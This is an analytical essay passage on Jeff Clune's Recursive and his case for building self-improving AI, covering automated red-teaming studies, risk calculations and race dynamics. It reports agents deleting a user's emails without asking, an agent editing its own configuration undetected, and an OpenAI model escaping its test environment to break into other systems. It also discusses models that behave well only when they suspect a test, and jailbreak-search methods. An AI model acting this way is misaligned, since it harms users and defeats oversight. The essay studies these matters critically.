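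*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a real grid of this kind, with ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. Clune was not an author, but the method builds on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm he published with Jean-Baptiste Mouret in 2015, and some of the authors now work at Recursive. One language model rewrites a request to suit another cell, the target model answers it, and a third model judges whether the answer is more harmful than the answer to that cell's current request. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 requests in the grid drew unsafe answers from small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% did from two other models. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe. In a sample, it agreed with humans 81% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 83% of the time.

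The researchers then tried to make Llama 2 safer by training it to refuse 1,200 of the requests. The success rate of 300 others, which were not used in the training, fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model lost almost no general ability. But when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new requests worked. The 39% figure is the better guide to safety against a determined attacker, who would look for new attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and training to lower it.

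Rainbow Teaming can only fill in categories that people have thought of. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) looks for abilities and failures that nobody had thought to test. One model invents a task and writes code to score it. A second model attempts the task, and the program keeps tasks that differ in an interesting way from those it has already kept. In 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, the method kept 1,330 tasks. Some exposed surprising failures, such as getting three simple arithmetic operations in a row wrong. Human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks valid.

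Even so, the search was incomplete, since about a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new at the end. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was used as the scientist instead, it produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, many of a different kind. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to "augment, not replace" existing safety tests.

Foundation Model Self-Play pits two sides against each other. In one experiment, based on a game called Gandalf, a language model guards a secret password with one of seven levels of defence. A foundation model writes small programs that try to extract the password, then uses the results to write more. The best version uses a quality-diversity search that doesn't need a fixed grid, because the foundation model judges whether a new program is different enough to keep. The attackers beat the first six levels but never the seventh, which combined the defences of the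 previous four.

The researchers then had the foundation model write new defences, which also had to keep answering harmless questions. Within ten rounds, the defences stopped all 18 strong attackers chosen to test them. Dharna and colleagues suggest that automated self-play would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it found them. But those attackers came from the earlier experiment and had not adapted to the new defences. The 39% in the Rainbow Teaming study shows how much such adaptation can matter.

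### How far the safety claim holds

The three studies strongly support the first half of Clune's claim, that open-ended search finds varied failures cheaply. The evidence for the second half, on patching those failures, is weaker. In one study, the model was still fairly easy to attack after it was repaired. Another study fixed a password game, and Automated Capability Discovery identified failures for developers to repair but did not repair any.

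All three methods also need a way to recognise failures. This is easy in Gandalf, where the attacker either has the password or doesn't. In Automated Capability Discovery, the automated judge agreed well with people overall (0.86 out of 1 on a standard measure), but less well on tasks that people rated very difficult. Those tasks matter most for superintelligence, whose work people might be unable to check.

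A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be an even harder problem. An empty cell in the grid could mean that the model is safe there, or that it recognised a strange request as a test and behaved well for that reason. The search cannot distinguish between the two, and none of the three studies was designed to measure the difference. In *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests of bad behaviour and used cases that arose while researchers were working on something else. Foundation models still failed in these cases, which suggests that the problem is not just a product of artificial tests, but the cases don't show how much a model hides during a test.

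Clune and his co-authors had not claimed to know how to make open-ended search safe. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to choose tasks that people would find interesting, so that a learning system would not waste time on endless trivial variations. The paper opens by making the benefits of more powerful AI conditional on solving the problems of "AI safety and existential risk". A one-paragraph appendix suggests that feedback from people or another AI could steer the choice of tasks away from dangerous ones, but adds that researchers still need to find out how well this would work and to invent better methods.

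Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, first posted in 2025, ask for much more. They argue that nobody can certify an open-ended system once and for all, because it keeps producing things that its testers have not seen. They define the estimated risk of a result *A* at time *t* as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where *h(A)* is the harm that *A* would do and *M_t* is what observers know at that time. The formula is simply the harm they should expect given their present knowledge. They accept a result if its estimated risk is below some threshold. One result may pass while a later and stranger one, from the same system, does not. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, approving the twentieth agent would not vouch for its descendants. The formula shows how a safety check can go out of date, but not that it will, since a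 surprising result may also be harmless.

Sheth and colleagues add reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people use on their own accounts. In one, an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox after losing an earlier instruction to ask first. In another, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These agents are not fully open-ended, but both failures developed during use, so a test before release would not have helped.

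They therefore want monitoring throughout a system's life, with lightweight automated checks that pass doubtful cases to people. They propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move from known safe behaviour, and tests that change as the system changes. They also want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and want companies to have outsiders help assess catastrophic risks. Like Clune, they see Rainbow Teaming as an important point in favour of open-ended methods. But they want researchers to attack the whole process as it unfolds, whereas the three methods Clune cites test one fixed model at a time.

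## Why does he build self-improving AI despite the risks, and do his reasons hold?

Clune started Recursive with seven other people. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the two venture capital firms that led the investment, names them as Richard Socher (the chief executive), Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi. By May 2026 the company had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, from investors including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. It had fewer than 30 employees and no product at the time, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

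In its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Recursive calls AI that recursively improves itself the "fastest path to superintelligence" and says open-ended algorithms are the way to get there. It plans to automate AI research first and the other sciences later. The plan is recognisably Clune's 2019 proposal, with far more funding.

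In July Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud. Amazon (2026) reported that the system had already set records on three benchmarks, including NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model fastest. In October Recursive released its first model, Flint, which writes code and is small enough to run on a laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, writes that the research system helped build nearly every part of Flint. It worked on the training data, searched for an architecture, compressed the model and wrote code to run it faster. People worked alongside the system, and building Flint took under four months.

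Flint is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of making a model, but weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement, because a small laptop model is unlikely to be a better researcher than the system that made it.

Clune does not think self-improving AI has arrived. In July he told the German magazine Der Spiegel that he saw about a 10% chance of it within two years and a 50% chance within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). Spread evenly, those figures come to about 0.4 percentage points a month for the first two years and about 1.1 a month over the next three, which puts rough numbers on his 2024 remark that a breakthrough could come "any month". He compared the field to AI image generation a decade earlier, and said that solutions to all the obstacles exist but need refining. In the same article, Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis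 on self-improving AI, was more doubtful because people still choose which part of the code to improve and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

### The case he makes

In the essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he has thought about the question for over a decade and has lost sleep over it many nights. He tells readers who worry about self-improving AI, "I am one of you."

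Clune starts with the tragedies he thinks superintelligence could relieve or even end. Parents lose children to leukemia, and people watch their own parents decline with Alzheimer's disease. Many people lack food, clean water or schooling, and humanity is destroying ecosystems to get what it wants. He expects massive disruption on the way to these benefits and says society will have to rethink how it shares resources, but he believes the good will outweigh the harm.

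He also believes humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is work to make it safe. He respects people who refuse to take part, but wants those who care about safety to work on it. His last reason is that open-ended algorithms and self-improvement can themselves make AI safer.

Clune has a financial interest in self-improving AI, since a co-founder normally owns part of the company. In the essay he mentions Recursive but not what he might gain from it. His financial interest is a good reason to check his arguments closely, and it could make him slower to give them up. But it can't be their source, because in 2019 he was already arguing that technology does more good than harm, that humanity would not decline to take the fastest path, and that people who build AI-GAs should also work on safety.

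### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

A simple calculation shows what the argument from benefits requires. Give a world without superintelligence a value of zero. Let *B* be the value of success, *L* the loss if humanity dies out, and *p* the chance that building superintelligence leads to extinction. If those are the only two outcomes, building is worth on average

(1 − p)B − pL,

which is above zero only when

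p < B / (B + L).

If extinction would be as bad as success would be good, building is better than never building if the chance of extinction is below 50%. If extinction would be nine times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. These ratios are illustrations, and people disagree widely about the right one. Someone who counts only people alive today might choose a low ratio, since all of them will eventually die and success might give them much longer lives. Someone who also counts every future generation would probably choose a much higher one, although success could make that future better too.

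Clune writes that the technology is "likely to be massively net beneficial", but that alone does not justify building it. With an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of extinction, a good outcome would be likely, but the expected harm would outweigh the expected benefit for anyone who thinks extinction is at least five times as bad as success is good. He gives no probability of catastrophe in the essay and does not say how he weighs extinction against success, so readers cannot tell whether the expected benefit is greater by his own estimate.

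The formula also compares building with never building, and few people who want to slow AI down propose to stop forever. They mostly want to wait until it is safer. Suppose that the chance of extinction is *p₀* if developers build now and *p₁* if they first spend ten years on safety research, and that the delay costs *D*. Waiting is better when

(p₀ − p₁)(B + L) > D.

Suppose *B* is 1, *L* is 9, and ten years of research would cut the risk from 5% to 3%. Building now is worth 0.5, so it is much better than never building. But cutting the risk by two percentage points adds 0.2, so waiting is better still unless the delay loses more than a fifth of the value of success. A person can therefore accept everything Clune says about the benefits and still think he should wait.

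People who die of leukemia or Alzheimer's disease during the ten-year delay will never receive the cure, and Clune's examples are most persuasive as an argument about these people. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk and no one less careful builds the technology first. The essay does not discuss delay, but Clune believes the technology is inevitable, so he might answer that he cannot choose between now and later on everyone's behalf if others will go ahead anyway.

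### Would someone else build it anyway?

Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its arrival date and the number of companies racing to build it can still change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models self-improvement as a set of feedback loops. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the strengths of all the links in a loop. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are getting stronger but cannot yet sustain an acceleration by themselves. Recursive's business is to strengthen those links, so its success could make self-improving AI arrive sooner.

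Recursive might have little effect on when self-improving AI arrives. The largest AI companies are pursuing the same goal with much more computing power. Several other startups are pursuing it too, and Recursive's investors might have funded one of them if Clune had stayed at his university. But if Recursive is too small to affect the timing, it may also be too small to affect how safely others build the technology. Clune needs other developers to adopt Recursive's safety methods without learning from its advances in self-improvement, and they have an obvious incentive to use both.

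The game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the choice facing a developer whose rival could also start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both sides. He first assumes that the risks add up, so that if both start, each ends with 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is 3/4, each developer does better by starting, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends with −1/2, whereas each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises here only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both gain when both start, while above 1, starting leaves a developer worse off whatever the rival does.

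Conitzer then makes the opposite assumption, that self-improvement is either safe for everyone or disastrous for everyone, and nobody knows which. A second attempt then adds no danger. With *r* at 3/2, one developer's results look like this:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer starts** | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Developer holds off** | −3/2 | 0 |

The argument from inevitability is strongest when a developer is certain that the rival will start. The developer should then start too, because the danger exists either way and joining at least brings the benefit. But if the rival is willing to hold off, both do best by holding off, and neither then has a reason to change course.

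Conitzer compares the situation to two people sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each might do so because the neighbour's candles would burn the place down anyway. He suggests they could fall into this habit over years of safely lighting tiny candles, then carry on when the shops sell only big ones. AI developers may be doing something similar, having got used to racing when their systems were much weaker.

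He thinks the truth is between his two assumptions, and acknowledges that real developers may never face a single moment when they decide to start. Still, the model shows a gap in Clune's reasoning. Companies decide partly on what they expect their rivals to do, so each new company that calls the technology inevitable and starts building gives the others another reason to continue. One company holding back may achieve little unless others do too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in September when he called slowing AI a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*).

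The model also treats its two developers as equally dangerous, which leaves out Clune's best reply. Some developers are more careful than others, and if the careful ones stay out, the careless ones will do the work. Clune can fairly claim to be one of the careful ones. He was writing about the special dangers of open-ended algorithms years before most people had heard of them, and few others know the methods as well.

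How much this reply justifies depends on how a new competitor affects the other companies. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if a careless company gets there first and 5% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins a field of careless ones and has a one-in-ten chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 10% to 9.5%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each company's risk by a tenth, to 11% and 5.5%, the overall risk is about 10.5%, higher than if the careful company had stayed out. With these invented numbers, an increase of just over a twentieth in each company's risk is enough to cancel the benefit.

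There are reasons to expect Recursive to hurry somewhat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely when a rival is only a few months behind the leader, and this means a company has more to lose by pausing for safety checks. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every company building the most advanced models to invest too little in safety. That includes Anthropic, whose founders also said that careful people should be at the front. This does not prove that Recursive will underinvest in safety too, but founders' good intentions are evidently not much protection against competitive pressure.

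### Can self-improvement make AI safer?

Clune's third reason has the most direct evidence, though the methods he cites have been better at finding failures than at fixing them. He and others developed these methods before Recursive existed, by testing other people's models. The methods are a good reason to do open-ended safety research, which doesn't require trying to build superintelligence by the fastest route.

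A more ambitious argument, and a better justification for the company, is that an AI system that can improve AI research might also improve alignment research faster than people could. Conitzer thinks some help of this kind is a good idea, but objects to handing over all of alignment research. He argues that once people start such a system and step back, it either shares humanity's aims or it does not, and building it was their last alignment work. They would have to get that work right without knowing what kind of AI the process will produce. It might be a much stronger version of today's AI, one that runs its own factories, or one whose ideas people cannot follow at all. He calls relying on this approach a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing if self-improvement goes ahead anyway.

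Recursive's system set records on tasks with an automatic score, such as the time needed to train a model. A search can make fast progress when success is easy to measure, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a very capable system would behave well when it is free to do otherwise. Yang's point about AI judging its own work applies especially here. A loop that improves whatever it can measure would probably raise abilities faster than safety, unless its builders deliberately hold the abilities back.

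Conitzer quotes a 2026 post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who think that slow processes such as drug trials and elections will still limit how quickly the loop changes most people's lives. That could give society time to notice and correct problems, but it is less reassuring if developers can no longer control the system. Conitzer notes that Favaro and Clark also encourage work on how to slow or pause the technology.

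### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the *Science* paper that Clune co-wrote, has similar fears but has drawn a very different practical conclusion. On October 8, 2026, he published an open appeal to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in the newsletter Transformer (Bengio, 2026). It followed a summer in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, because people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model.

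Bengio rejects the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each American company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, describing colleagues who were resigned to the race and tried to do their own part as safely as possible. Clune's second reason is close to that attitude, though he states it more hopefully.

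Bengio also says that for years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe that he could keep doing the work he loved. His experience suggests that things other than money can bias a researcher, though he does not mention Clune, and his experience is not evidence about anyone else's motives. Clune has spent most of his career on AI that invents and improves AI, so he would have had a strong personal reason to think the work worthwhile even if he had never founded a company.

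The appeal also has weaknesses. Mass departures might slow the companies down, but they might also leave them with fewer people willing to object. Bengio is also recruiting readers for his own alternative, which is to build AI at LawZero, the nonprofit that Clune advised until 2026. He writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, this would set the limit on *p* at zero, which no developer of capable AI, including LawZero, could be sure of meeting. His case is stronger on incentives, because LawZero has no shareholders and has more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

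Five days after the appeal, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined more than 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and to record failures. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) does not mention Clune, but it names only three signatories, so his absence from the article is only weak evidence about his view. Der Spiegel published its interview with Clune before both appeals, and the article does not report him taking a position on slowing down.

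Clune has more power than most of the people Bengio was addressing. As one of eight co-founders of a small company, he can help decide when it stops, whereas a safety researcher at a large company may be unable to change its course. The *Science* paper asked companies for specific public commitments. Recursive promises on its home page to "prioritize safety". In his essay, Clune promises to scale up that work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he does not name an ability that would make the company pause, or an outsider who could check whether it had kept its word.
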